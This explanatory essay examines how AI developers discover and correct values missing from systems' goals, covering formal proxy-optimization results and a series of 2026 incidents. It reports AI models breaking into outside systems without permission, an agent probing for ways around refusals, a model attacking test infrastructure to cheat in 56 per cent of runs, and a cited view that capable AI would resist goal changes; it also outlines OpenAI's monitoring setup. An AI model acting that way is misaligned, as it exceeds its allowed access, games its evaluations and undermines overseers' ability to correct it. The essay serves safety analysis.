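The woman's push was ambiguous because it changed several things at once. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes keeping the robot's motion fixed and letting the person move the objects around it. If someone dislikes an arm passing over a laptop, she replays the motion and moves the laptop until she finds the result acceptable. The arm's path, speed and posture have not changed, so only the laptop's new position can explain the improvement.

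The researchers tested this with a laptop and a cup side by side. When the examples consisted of moving the arm away, all four models learned to avoid the area around both objects, and none learned that the laptop was the problem. When the examples consisted of moving the laptop, one model learned something close to the correct rule. Two others learned to avoid too wide an area, and the fourth, an earlier method, could not connect the problem to the laptop. Better feedback was therefore not enough unless the model could use it. The successful model received a description of each object's type and its position relative to the arm, which the researchers had designed by hand.

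The evidence is preliminary because Ngui and colleagues made all the examples themselves and don't yet know whether ordinary people would edit a scene this way. The person editing must also know what bothers her well enough to move the right object, although she doesn't have to put it into words.

The idea could apply to chatbots too. If two answers to the same request would not differ on some value, a developer could keep the answer fixed and change the user. For example, raters might see the same finished code given to a professional with a deadline, then to a student with an exam the next day. If they approve of the first and object to the second, the code can't be the reason, so the developer would have evidence of a concern about the user that the assistant's goals may not include.

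### From a complaint to a new value

Ratings work best once a developer has identified a value. If a system measures competence, a million thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can help set the weight on competence; otherwise, they will adjust the weights on speed, tone and comments. Finding the missing value requires a different kind of feedback, and a few detailed reports may be more useful than many ratings.

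Those reports must come from people who could have noticed the loss, such as a programmer who has just spent a day without her assistant. She also needs a way to describe the problem in her own words, because a thumbs-down shows the developer only that something was wrong, and the learning algorithm will attribute the problem to whatever features it has.

The developer also has to keep the complaints that its existing measures can't explain, and have somebody read them. Most will turn out to be noise. OpenAI does not say how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that proved harmless, so we can't tell how many good releases a stricter rule would have delayed. A small follow-up test would reduce such delays. If several programmers say they feel lost without the assistant, the developer could give some of them hints and others complete answers for a month, then compare how well each group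 works alone.

Finally, someone must turn the finding into a measure that training and launch tests can use. OpenAI could do this quickly for sycophancy because it already had a name for the problem, a written rule against it and research under way. To measure users' competence, a developer would first have to arrange a day when they work without the assistant, and it has little reason to do that while users are satisfied.

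## Whether correction keeps pace with change

Once a developer understands what users are missing, building it into the next version takes time, and the current version stays in use meanwhile. Whether there is enough time depends on how fast the system changes things and how often people check the results. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell work out this relationship for a simplified world and prove under what conditions repeated correction is certain to help. Several incidents in 2026 give a rough idea of how long it takes to notice and correct a problem in practice.

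### A model of an incomplete goal

In the model, a person wants to improve the world but can act only through a powerful robot. The state of the world, s, is a list of all L attributes she cares about. Her utility, U(s), measures how good the state is for her and increases with each attribute. She can give the robot only a proxy objective that depends on J of these attributes, where J is smaller than L, so the remaining attributes are omitted values.

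The attributes compete for limited resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell represent this limit with a function C, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. Raising any attribute raises C, so once the resources run out, the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person knows only that the robot changes the world gradually and eventually pushes the proxy as high as the limit allows.

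How much an attribute matters at a given moment depends on its sensitivity:

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ).

Sensitivity is the gain in utility from a slight increase in attribute i, divided by the resources that increase uses up. It changes with the state because people usually gain less from something they already have plenty of. A programmer who codes unaided all day would gain little from an extra hour's practice. If she then relies on an assistant for a year and forgets most of what she knew, the same hour might be worth more to her than all the time the assistant saves. Leaving competence out of the assistant's goals could therefore be reasonable at launch and become a serious mistake later, even if the assistant stays the same.

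### Leaving the robot alone

Suppose the person sets the proxy once and never changes it. Under Theorem 1, if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could raise its score by reducing that attribute slightly and spending the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, so the state would not be final.

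An omitted attribute reaching its floor may not be a disaster, since the floor could be tolerable. Theorem 2 identifies when it is a disaster. Its main condition is, roughly, that moving too far in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad for the person. (Formally, for every level of utility u, the possible states at least as good as u form a closed and bounded set.) Diminishing returns make this likely, because further gains in one attribute eventually stop being worth the losses they cause in others. If the condition holds, optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy will eventually bring utility down to any given level, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This is true whichever attributes the person chose and however the robot searches. If the condition fails, the robot can pursue some incomplete proxies forever without such a loss.

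The result relies heavily on the assumption that every attribute draws on the same limited resources, but in practice values don't always compete. For example, an assistant that explains its code clearly may leave a programmer both more satisfied and more competent. The theorem also describes only the long run, so a developer can't use it to estimate whether the loss would arrive in a month or a century.

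### What regular correction can guarantee

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person intervene at regular intervals. At each review, she looks at the state's full history and either keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off.

Without further assumptions, this guarantees her nothing. Before the first review, a robot might destroy a vast amount of an omitted attribute to gain a tiny amount of an attribute included in the proxy. By Proposition 3, the best result she can be sure of is therefore zero, which she gets by switching the robot off immediately.

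To get a more useful answer, they assume that the robot is efficient, so it reduces an omitted attribute only when doing so increases something in the proxy. An efficient recommender system might show people less varied content to earn more from advertising, but it would not reduce variety if it gained nothing by doing so.

Theorem 3 gives a way to choose a proxy for such a robot. The person should include the J attributes with the highest sensitivities and score them as she values them in the current state. Within some neighbourhood of that state, every change that raises the proxy then also raises her true utility, because the robot moves resources from attributes where they do less good to attributes where they do more. However, sensitivities change as resources move, so the guarantee no longer holds once the state has moved far enough.

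Proposition 4 turns this into a method. Let ε be the robot's maximum speed, δ the time between reviews and r the distance over which the current proxy remains safe. Between two reviews the state can move at most εδ, so the person is certain to gain if

εδ < r.

At the next review she works out the new sensitivities, chooses a new proxy and repeats the process. The robot must not change the world faster than people can react, so a robot that works twice as fast needs reviews twice as often.

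The theorem shows that r is greater than zero but not how large it is. The safe distance also tends to shrink as things improve, because the sensitivities get closer together. The guarantee ends when the top J + 1 sensitivities are equal. A review schedule that was adequate in the first year may therefore be too slow in the third, even if the robot has not sped up.

These steps guarantee improvement but not the best possible result. Under Proposition 5, the process reaches the best state the resources allow if the robot also leaves every attribute outside its proxy unchanged. At each review, the person gives the robot a proxy of the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivities, so it moves resources from where they do the least good to where they do the most. But a robot would have trouble leaving attributes unchanged if nobody had told it what they were, and people wouldn't always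 want it to. For example, a coding assistant that kept the user's competence constant would have to prevent a beginner from learning.

### A recommender system with numbers

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that chooses what to show users of an online platform. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, partly because well-being is extremely hard to measure. In simulation, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same happens when the proxy includes any other pair of attributes.

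Suppose revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being start at (1, 1, 7, 7), each with a floor of zero. Utility starts at 16 and would peak at 20 if the system shared its resources equally, at (5, 5, 5, 5). But nothing makes the system stop there, so it continues until diversity and well-being reach zero and utility falls to 14.1.

To see how this looks to a reviewer, write the state as (x, x, y, y), where

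x = √50·sin θ and y = √50·cos θ.

The angle θ starts at about 8 degrees and reaches 90 when everything has gone to the proxy. Suppose it increases by 10 degrees a month, and the designers review the system every quarter but leave the proxy unchanged.

| Months since launch | Proxy score | True utility | True utility at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 3 | 8.7 | 19.9 | 18.4 |
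| 6 | 13.1 | 18.4 | 14.1 |
| 9 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The starting values, floors and speeds are illustrative and do not come from the paper. With floors of zero, the losses stay modest. The unlimited loss in Theorem 2 would need much lower floors and a resource limit that allows attributes to fall that far. (With squares, none can go below −10.)

A reviewer who sees only the proxy would have no cause for concern, because it has risen at every review. One who sees true utility would notice a decline at six months. But if change happened twice as fast, her first review would show true utility at 18.4, up from 16 at the start, and she could not tell that it had already peaked and was falling. By her next review, diversity and well-being would be gone.

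Even a perfectly informed reviewer can be too slow. In this example an attribute's sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ), so scarce attributes matter most. At the three-month review, revenue and engagement have a sensitivity of 0.115, against 0.090 for diversity and well-being. Following Theorem 3, the reviewer correctly keeps the proxy as it is. Utility peaks three weeks later and falls to 18.4 by her next review. She then switches the proxy to diversity and well-being, and after another quarter utility is back at 19.9. With monthly reviews she would have switched sooner, and utility would never have dropped below 19.8 after the third month. If the system moved twice as fast and reviews stayed quarterly, she would switch the proxy at three months, and the system would overshoot so far that utility would be back at 16 by six months.

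The example also shows how the time the system can safely run gets shorter. At launch, it could run for more than seven months before users were worse off than when it started. At the three-month review, it could run for only about six weeks before they were worse off than on the day of the review.

So far the reviewer has been able to undo any harm, because the system will rebuild well-being as readily as it reduced it. But suppose that users leave for good once well-being falls below 2. At 10 degrees a month, the designers would have about 16 days after the six-month review to act before users left. At twice that speed, they would have about eight days after the three-month review.

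### What the guarantee asks of people

Besides a slow and efficient robot, the proof requires that the person see the whole state of the world at each review, not just the attributes in the proxy. She has to know what she cares about, and how much, to work out which sensitivities are highest. She also has to remain able to change the proxy or switch the robot off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call preserving this ability key to their solution and note that the robot must not hinder her. If MIRI is right that a sufficiently capable AI would resist changes to its goals, this requirement would fail just when the robot was fastest.

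The model requires the person to know what she cares about, which is especially demanding for omitted values. In the model, the robot's goals leave out an attribute because there was no room for it, but the person knows about the attribute and can bring it in when it becomes important. Many omitted values, however, are missing because nobody thought of them. They would never appear in her calculation of the sensitivities, so she wouldn't bring them in however often she reviewed the system.

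Tacit values are an intermediate case. A moderator may feel that a community has turned unpleasant without being able to explain why. That feeling is enough for her to switch the recommender off, since she needs only to judge that things have got worse, but not enough for her to write a better proxy. If the quarterly review consists of a dashboard, she may not even switch it off, because she won't see what she would have recognised as unpleasant. Developers can reduce this problem by having reviewers spend time on the platform, or with the programmers, before they look at the figures.

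The model also assumes that the person sees the state, understands it and changes the proxy instantly. Real developers take some time, d, to do this, so the state can move up to ε(δ + d) before a correction takes effect. If d is several months, daily reviews won't help much.

### How long discovery took in 2026

AI companies reported several incidents in 2026 that allow estimates of d. In all of them, AI models entered computer systems without permission, which the models' developers already wanted to prevent. The incidents therefore show how long people take to detect a known kind of fault, and an omitted value would probably take longer to find.

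The fastest case was the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, OpenAI's models attacked on 11 July and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to software developer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day to ask about the attack, unaware that its own models were responsible. On 19 July, OpenAI discovered that models had broken out of its testing environment. The next day, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

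OpenAI took eight days to find the problem and another day to identify what had happened. It published its account on 21 July, ten days after the attack (OpenAI, 2026). This was a favourable case for detection, because Hugging Face had a security team that noticed the intrusion and a strong reason to complain. Even so, the models were much faster. By Willison's timeline, they gained administrator control over several of Hugging Face's computer clusters in under 13 hours.

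Discovery took far longer in Australia. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that on 18 June an OpenAI model looking for figures on medical spending found a way to run its own instructions on the server of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out about eight weeks later, in mid-August, while re-examining old training and testing activity after the Hugging Face incident. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. OpenAI said it had wanted to complete its investigation first but should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

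The delay continued after OpenAI emailed a public inbox that staff checked once a day. They read the email on 11 September, told the national cyber security agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Australians heard about the incident on 24 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records. The delay therefore probably did little harm in this case.

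There had been signs from the beginning. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent ran into clear refusals and kept looking for ways around them, according to the Ukrainian news site bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. But the government's systems did not detect the breach, and OpenAI found it only because a more conspicuous incident prompted it to look. Similarly, an obvious fault in GPT-4o drew OpenAI's attention to people's use of ChatGPT for personal advice. Depending on such luck would be risky, because a serious omission might not coincide with anything conspicuous.

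Anthropic's and Google's cases fall in the same range, though the dates are less precise. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) explains that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access during tests in which staff had accidentally connected them to the internet. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the incidents went back to April and that Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July, so the earliest took at least three months to become public. bzh.life's coverage of the Medicare breach mentions a similar incident in May, when Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a test, so the public learned of it within five months.

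We only know about incidents that somebody found, so typical delays may be longer than these. But most of the incidents happened before companies tightened their monitoring in response.

### How far models move in the meantime

How much the delays matter depends on how much changes during them. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a doubling time of about four months for a version of this measure that requires a higher success rate.

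At those rates, the tasks that leading models can handle would have grown 60 to 90 per cent longer during the 84 days between the Medicare access and OpenAI's email. During the ten days of the Hugging Face case, the growth would have been only 6 to 8 per cent. (METR warned in May that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the trend for the newest models is uncertain.)

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single index. According to its September 2026 data insight, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the score would rise about three points during the 84-day Medicare delay. That is roughly a fifth of the difference between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026. By this measure, the change during the delay was noticeable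 but not enormous.

A developer that needs three months to notice a fault can train and release a successor before it knows the fault exists. OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a week before it told Australia what an earlier model had done in June. 9to5Mac reported that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, less than three months after publishing safety information on Fable 5.

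None of these figures directly measures ε, which in the model is how fast a system changes the things people care about. That speed depends on what the system can do, how many people use it, and what they use it for. If every programmer in a country started using a modestly capable system in the same month, it could change far more than a brilliant system with a hundred users.

Frequent releases also help because each one is a chance to correct something. If a developer releases twice as often without speeding up overall progress, δ halves and each step is smaller. But this doesn't shorten d. Programmers who are losing their skills take just as long to notice, however often the developer updates their assistant.

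### Faster monitoring

OpenAI has tried to reduce its delays. It concedes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that its earlier monitoring did not cover all training and use of models with tools. The new system continuously checks a model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and its whole sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system raising a concern. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. Monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it covers.

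If this works as intended, d will fall from weeks to about an hour for some kinds of fault. However, the investigators look for faults that people have already identified, namely unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. These don't include an assistant gradually making a programmer dependent on it.

Correcting a fault takes longer than detecting it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI immediately stopped running its leading models in research clusters for work that could execute code or reach the internet. It restored some of this work fairly quickly, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company did not restart a large training run until new security requirements were in place on 28 August. OpenAI had taken nine days to discover the problem and identify its cause, and it took another 39 days to put the requirements in place.

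The repair seems to have worked on the fault OpenAI knew about. The company built a test from the incident, in which a model faces very difficult security tasks and can cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in, tried this in 56 per cent of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. The difference is impressive, but the test came from a failure staff had already studied, and OpenAI both designed the test and reported the result.

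### Slowing down

If people can't react faster, the other way to satisfy εδ < r is to reduce ε. Many people in the industry came to favour this during 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI systems may soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. The signatories wrote that society may need the option to buy time, but that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for deliberately setting the pace do not exist yet. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

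In August, OpenAI voluntarily slowed work on its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached a critical level of ability in cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra where that work did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as possibly the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. On 18 August, OpenAI added that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold.

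OpenAI's reasoning changed slightly over the summer. In July, it wrote that safety must keep pace with capabilities, and by August that its ability to understand, align and secure its models must stay ahead of capabilities. The later wording is closer to what the theoretical model requires, since the person has to choose a new proxy before the state leaves the safe neighbourhood. By 1 September, OpenAI was also saying that its responsibility includes being willing to slow down when protections are not sufficient.

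Days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said that its own most capable models would not require one if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios. The companies' positions had moved closer by 12 September. That day, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

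Anthropic later acted on this. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports. He said no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic wanted the new generation to meet a higher safety standard than it could yet achieve, and was moving more than a hundred employees to work on this. Amodei also proposed requiring companies to assess risks before each training run and before using a model internally, as well as before release. This would give developers more opportunities to stop a model, the first of them before it had changed anything.

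How long a pause should last depends on what it is for. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than aim for a fixed delay, according to Axios. Two weeks may well be enough to improve the isolation of a training system. But OpenAI took four times that long to find the Medicare access, and two weeks is far too short to learn whether programmers are losing their skills.

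A pause in training can still help with slow effects of this kind. Models already on the market stay in use, so people gain more experience with each generation before the next one arrives. Delaying a model's release postpones that experience. For discovering omitted values, it therefore matters whether a developer withholds the model entirely during the delay or gives a limited number of users access to it.

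### Objections to slowing down

One objection is that voluntary pauses will be short. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in August, and Axios observed that neither was stopping. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but said that how long such efforts last would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify alignment internally. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* adds that nobody outside the companies was acting as a referee. Anthropic's delay is also partial. UA.News notes that smaller research projects continued and were expected to make up some of the lost time, though Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress on safety was unsatisfactory in January.

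A more serious objection is that a company slowing down alone could make things worse. The Next Web reports that Anthropic gave this reason in February when it retreated from an earlier pledge to pause, arguing that the world ends up less safe if one company stops while its rivals race ahead. The argument has some force for omitted values. People are exposed to the combined pace of every system they use, so a careful company's pause would not protect them from an omission in a competitor's product. The argument is weaker for faults in a company's own systems, since OpenAI could reduce the risk of another break-in by its models regardless of what others did. Amodei responds that only law can ensure widespread compliance.

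Even a national law would leave other countries free to continue. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* examines the common belief that China would carry on at the same rate and take the lead. It estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. By following, they learn from American models, copy efficient methods and benefit from ideas that American companies have already tested. If following saves them about six months and American companies hold each new model back for six months, the gap may hardly change.

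ChinaTalk distinguishes such release delays from pacing, because companies could keep increasing capabilities while they held models back. Limiting computing power or the automation of research would slow the capabilities themselves. It would also greatly reduce the United States' lead, though probably not eliminate it. These estimates are for an untried policy and depend on how Chinese companies respond, but they suggest that fear of China is a weaker reason against moderate delays than many people assume.

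Supporters of iterative deployment object that slower releases mean slower learning. This is right about faults that appear within days of release, as GPT-4o's flattery did. It is less convincing for faults that take longer to appear than the interval between models, because a developer that replaces its model every few months never sees the effects of using the same one for two years.

A slower pace also does not by itself reveal which values are missing. If the recommender system moved at 5 degrees a month and its reviewers still saw only revenue and engagement, they would see both figures rise for 16 months instead of eight. True utility would peak after seven months and end at the same 14.1, unless someone used the extra time to ask users how the community had changed.

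## Whether an omission found late can still be put right

Extra time helps only while a correction is still possible. Suppose the recommender system's reviewers eventually ask users how the community has changed and learn that its well-being has collapsed. They could quickly rewrite the system's goals, but users and advertisers would already have adapted to the existing system in many ways.

### Collingridge's dilemma

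David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

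Iterative deployment helps with the first half of the dilemma, because use often reveals effects that planning misses. It may worsen the second half, because the users who show a developer what is wrong also come to rely on the product. By the time a release is wide enough to reveal a rare problem, so many people may depend on the product that the problem is hard to fix.

Collingridge defined control cost as the cost of remedying a decision that turns out to be mistaken. He found it was high for large, capital-intensive projects with long lead times, such as nuclear power stations and system-built tower blocks. AI software seems to have a much lower control cost, since OpenAI could change GPT-4o's instructions in one night when the model was flattering people. But most of the control cost may lie outside the software, since a hospital that has let its repair staff go can't replace them in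 one night.

He also described how a forecast can bring about the dependence it predicts. Energy planners who fear a shortage build enough capacity to meet generous estimates of demand, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and the predicted demand appears. Similarly, a software firm that expects assistants to write all its code may stop training beginners, and some years later it will need the assistants because nobody else can do the work.

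*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that the dilemma is real but less disabling than its strongest versions suggest. Industrial democracies have brought many environmental and safety risks under control, usually by catching up late. For example, they put millions of dirty cars on the road and then cleaned them up. The article counts this approach as a success only if nature is "sufficiently forgiving", with no sudden collapse or irreversible change in the meantime.

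Catching up was easiest when a technology, even a new one, did harm in a familiar way. It was harder when people first had to discover how the harm happened, when the harm depended on how people responded, or when the technology was too loosely defined to regulate as one thing. The article puts artificial intelligence in this last group. An omitted value could involve all three difficulties at once, as a programmer's lost competence probably would.

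### Users who want the old version back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the older model, and others thought of it as a companion. Within about a day, Altman said paying users could have it back. He admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people, and he later promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day.

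OpenAI had already undone the flattering April update, and in August it was replacing an old model with a new one, not repairing a known fault. But people attached to a model would probably protest in the same way if the developer were removing it to correct an omission. Users' attachment delayed this withdrawal by about six months, which would be tolerable for many faults. The withdrawal ended peacefully for most users because they had moved to newer models by then. OpenAI could also withdraw the model over users' objections because it ran the model on its own computers.

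The remaining 0.1 per cent was probably hundreds of thousands of people, given how many people used ChatGPT. They were presumably among the most attached users. If the omitted value were independence from the assistant, the people most harmed by its omission would be the last to accept the correction, and the correction would hurt them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) lists attachment among the social mechanisms that could change the course of AI. Another is reactance, which is people's resistance to having a choice taken away. Both were probably at work in August 2025. A developer can reduce reactance by giving notice and keeping the old version available for a while, but this prolongs whatever harm the old version does.

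### Dependence in the economy and the state

Individuals can choose another product, but a whole society would find it harder to stop relying on AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people could lose the power to demand changes without anyone taking it from them.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that institutions have always needed people. A state that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, even if its rulers don't care about them. If AI replaces human labour and judgement, that reason weakens. A state funded by AI profits would have little incentive to ensure its citizens are represented. Companies would need fewer workers, and AI would produce more of the culture that shapes what people want. Each replacement could seem sensible to whoever made it. Kulveit and colleagues call the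 result gradual disempowerment and expect it to be permanent. They add that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

This resembles the household robot and the vase. Nobody needed to give a tax office the goal of preserving citizens' influence, because the office depended on citizens. Once it no longer does, the omission starts to matter. By then, the people who would want to correct it have less to bargain with, because a strike by workers nobody needs will not persuade anyone.

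*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the economic part of the disempowerment argument unconvincing. Human wages may disappear, but people would still own the capital and receive the income from it. If AI systems earned money themselves, governments could tax more than half of it and give it to people. The critic also questions why the leaders of the United States, China and a few AI companies would let themselves lose control when they could ask truthful AI systems what was happening. The critic considers it about ten times less likely that everyone loses power although AI is technically aligned than that power becomes extremely concentrated in a few human hands or misalignment causes a catastrophe.

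The notes also include a point in favour of iterative deployment, which is that people can study a gradual problem as it develops and use powerful AI to help them respond. The critic therefore thinks much of the work can wait.

This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose power. It is less reassuring about omitted values, because a small group in control would notice and correct the omissions its own members feel. An omission that harmed only people outside the group could last as long as the group did. The case for waiting also assumes that people will want to know what is happening. In the critic's own attempt at a stronger version of the scenario, companies sell subtly addictive assistants, most people come to prefer assistants that play down the long-term risks, and they ignore rigorous studies showing that their assistants are unreliable.

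Jedlička objects to gradual disempowerment scenarios on different grounds. He says they include feedback that makes the harm worse but none that holds it back, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In reality, he argues, people interpret what is happening to them, organise, and sometimes reverse a trend. He borrows an image from the history of warfare, in which a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

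History supports his view that people resist, though he doesn't claim that they will succeed. Their resistance may also push in an unhelpful direction, as the campaign to restore GPT-4o shows. And if Kulveit and colleagues are right about bargaining power, resistance will be most effective early, when people have the least evidence that they need it.

### Copies that nobody can recall

OpenAI could retire GPT-4o because it had never published the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training and needed to run the model. Some developers do publish a model's weights. People can then run the model on their own computers and modify it, and the developer can't take it back.

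Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that could produce sexual images, became public in this way in October 2022. The next major version, released a month later, was trained on data with most such images filtered out, but many users disliked it and stayed with 1.5. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford reported finding child sexual abuse images in the dataset used to train the model, and recommended that sites stop distributing versions of the model that lacked safeguards. Runway, which had published 1.5, removed it from its Hugging Face page in August 2024, 22 months after its release, but anyone who had a copy could go on using and sharing it.

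Most of the correction loop worked here. People noticed the problem and traced it to the training data, and a corrected version had existed for more than a year. But the corrected version did not replace the copies already in use. T(correct) has no upper limit for those copies, because each owner must choose to stop using them.

Open weights can make omissions easier to find and correct, because outside researchers can examine the model directly and users can change it without the developer's permission. A programmer who is losing her skills could retrain an open assistant to give hints, even if its developer had no interest in offering that. So publishing the weights may be better than keeping them private when an omission mainly harms the person using the model. But when it harms other people, correcting it depends on the goodwill of everyone who has a copy. Old copies usually matter less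 as better models appear, but this won't help if the old model is already good enough to do the damage.

### Values that adapt to the system

The users who protested about GPT-4o knew what they had lost. An omission is harder to correct if people stop wanting what the system leaves out.

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study how this might happen to a whole population. Language models learn from people, people learn from the models' answers, and later models learn from those people. Qiu and colleagues suspect that this loop strengthens views that are already common until the alternatives fade. They call it "lock-in" when one set of ideas or values has become dominant and persistent.

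Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. At every step, each person takes a new, imprecise measurement and reports her current belief to the AI, which combines the reports and announces the result. She treats the announcement as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what she told the AI earlier, so in effect she counts her own opinion twice. She then reports the strengthened opinion to the AI.

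Let λ₁ be how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ how much each person trusts the AI, where 1 means that they take a stated belief at full strength and 0 that they ignore it. If

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1,

the group is certain to miss the truth, however long it goes on measuring. At or below 1, it is certain to reach the truth in the end. Above the threshold, the repeated opinions gain weight faster than new measurements do, so errors from the first few rounds never wash out. With 100 people, it is enough for both kinds of trust to exceed 0.1. The condition is not automatic in very large groups, because people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

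The researchers then simulated the process in words. They used a small language model to play 100 people with differing opinions on a question from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played an expert adviser whose opinions actually came from the group. In each round, the simulated people consulted the adviser and revised their views. On all four questions tested, opinions ended up tightly grouped near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the adviser and gave them no new facts during the simulation, so the results may be weak evidence about real people.

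Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence in about 838,000 real conversations between people and OpenAI's models over roughly a year. They picked out ideas that users raised about morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied these were. If the loop exists, variety should start to fall faster, or rise more slowly, each time a version trained on newer human data replaces an older one.

This happened at all three replacements in the data, on the researchers' main measure. Over the year, though, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users. When the researchers followed the most active 1 per cent of users individually, variety fell after new versions on all six measures, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early and say they don't know why the drops occurred.

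Even a confirmed drop would be far from showing lock-in. People may have raised fewer moral questions with a chatbot because they had found other uses for it, while still caring about the same things. The measure also depends on what users mention, so if people had never discussed a value with the chatbot, the data would not show its disappearance from their lives.

A forum essay, *AI models inherently alter "human values"*, argues that even a perfectly aligned system changes the people it serves. In its example, Gail likes archery, crafts and ukulele covers of video game music. A video service learns exactly what she likes and recommends videos to match. Three months later, she is obsessed with archery and the ukulele music irritates her. The service will annoy her if it keeps serving her original interests, but if it switches to her new ones, it will be following interests it helped to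 create.

A change in values is not in itself a loss. Friends and books change people too, and Gail may be glad that she took up archery. But a developer who wants to know whether anything is missing would have to ask Gail, and her answer now reflects three months of recommendations. A developer could learn more from people who remember life before the service, but after a generation there may be none left.

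### A system that does not accept correction

MIRI expects a sufficiently capable AI to resist changes to its goals. This would be a broader obstacle than those described so far, which all involve people. People's attachment or dependence usually protects a particular product or practice, but an AI that resisted changes to its goals could preserve every omission it still had, including those nobody had found.

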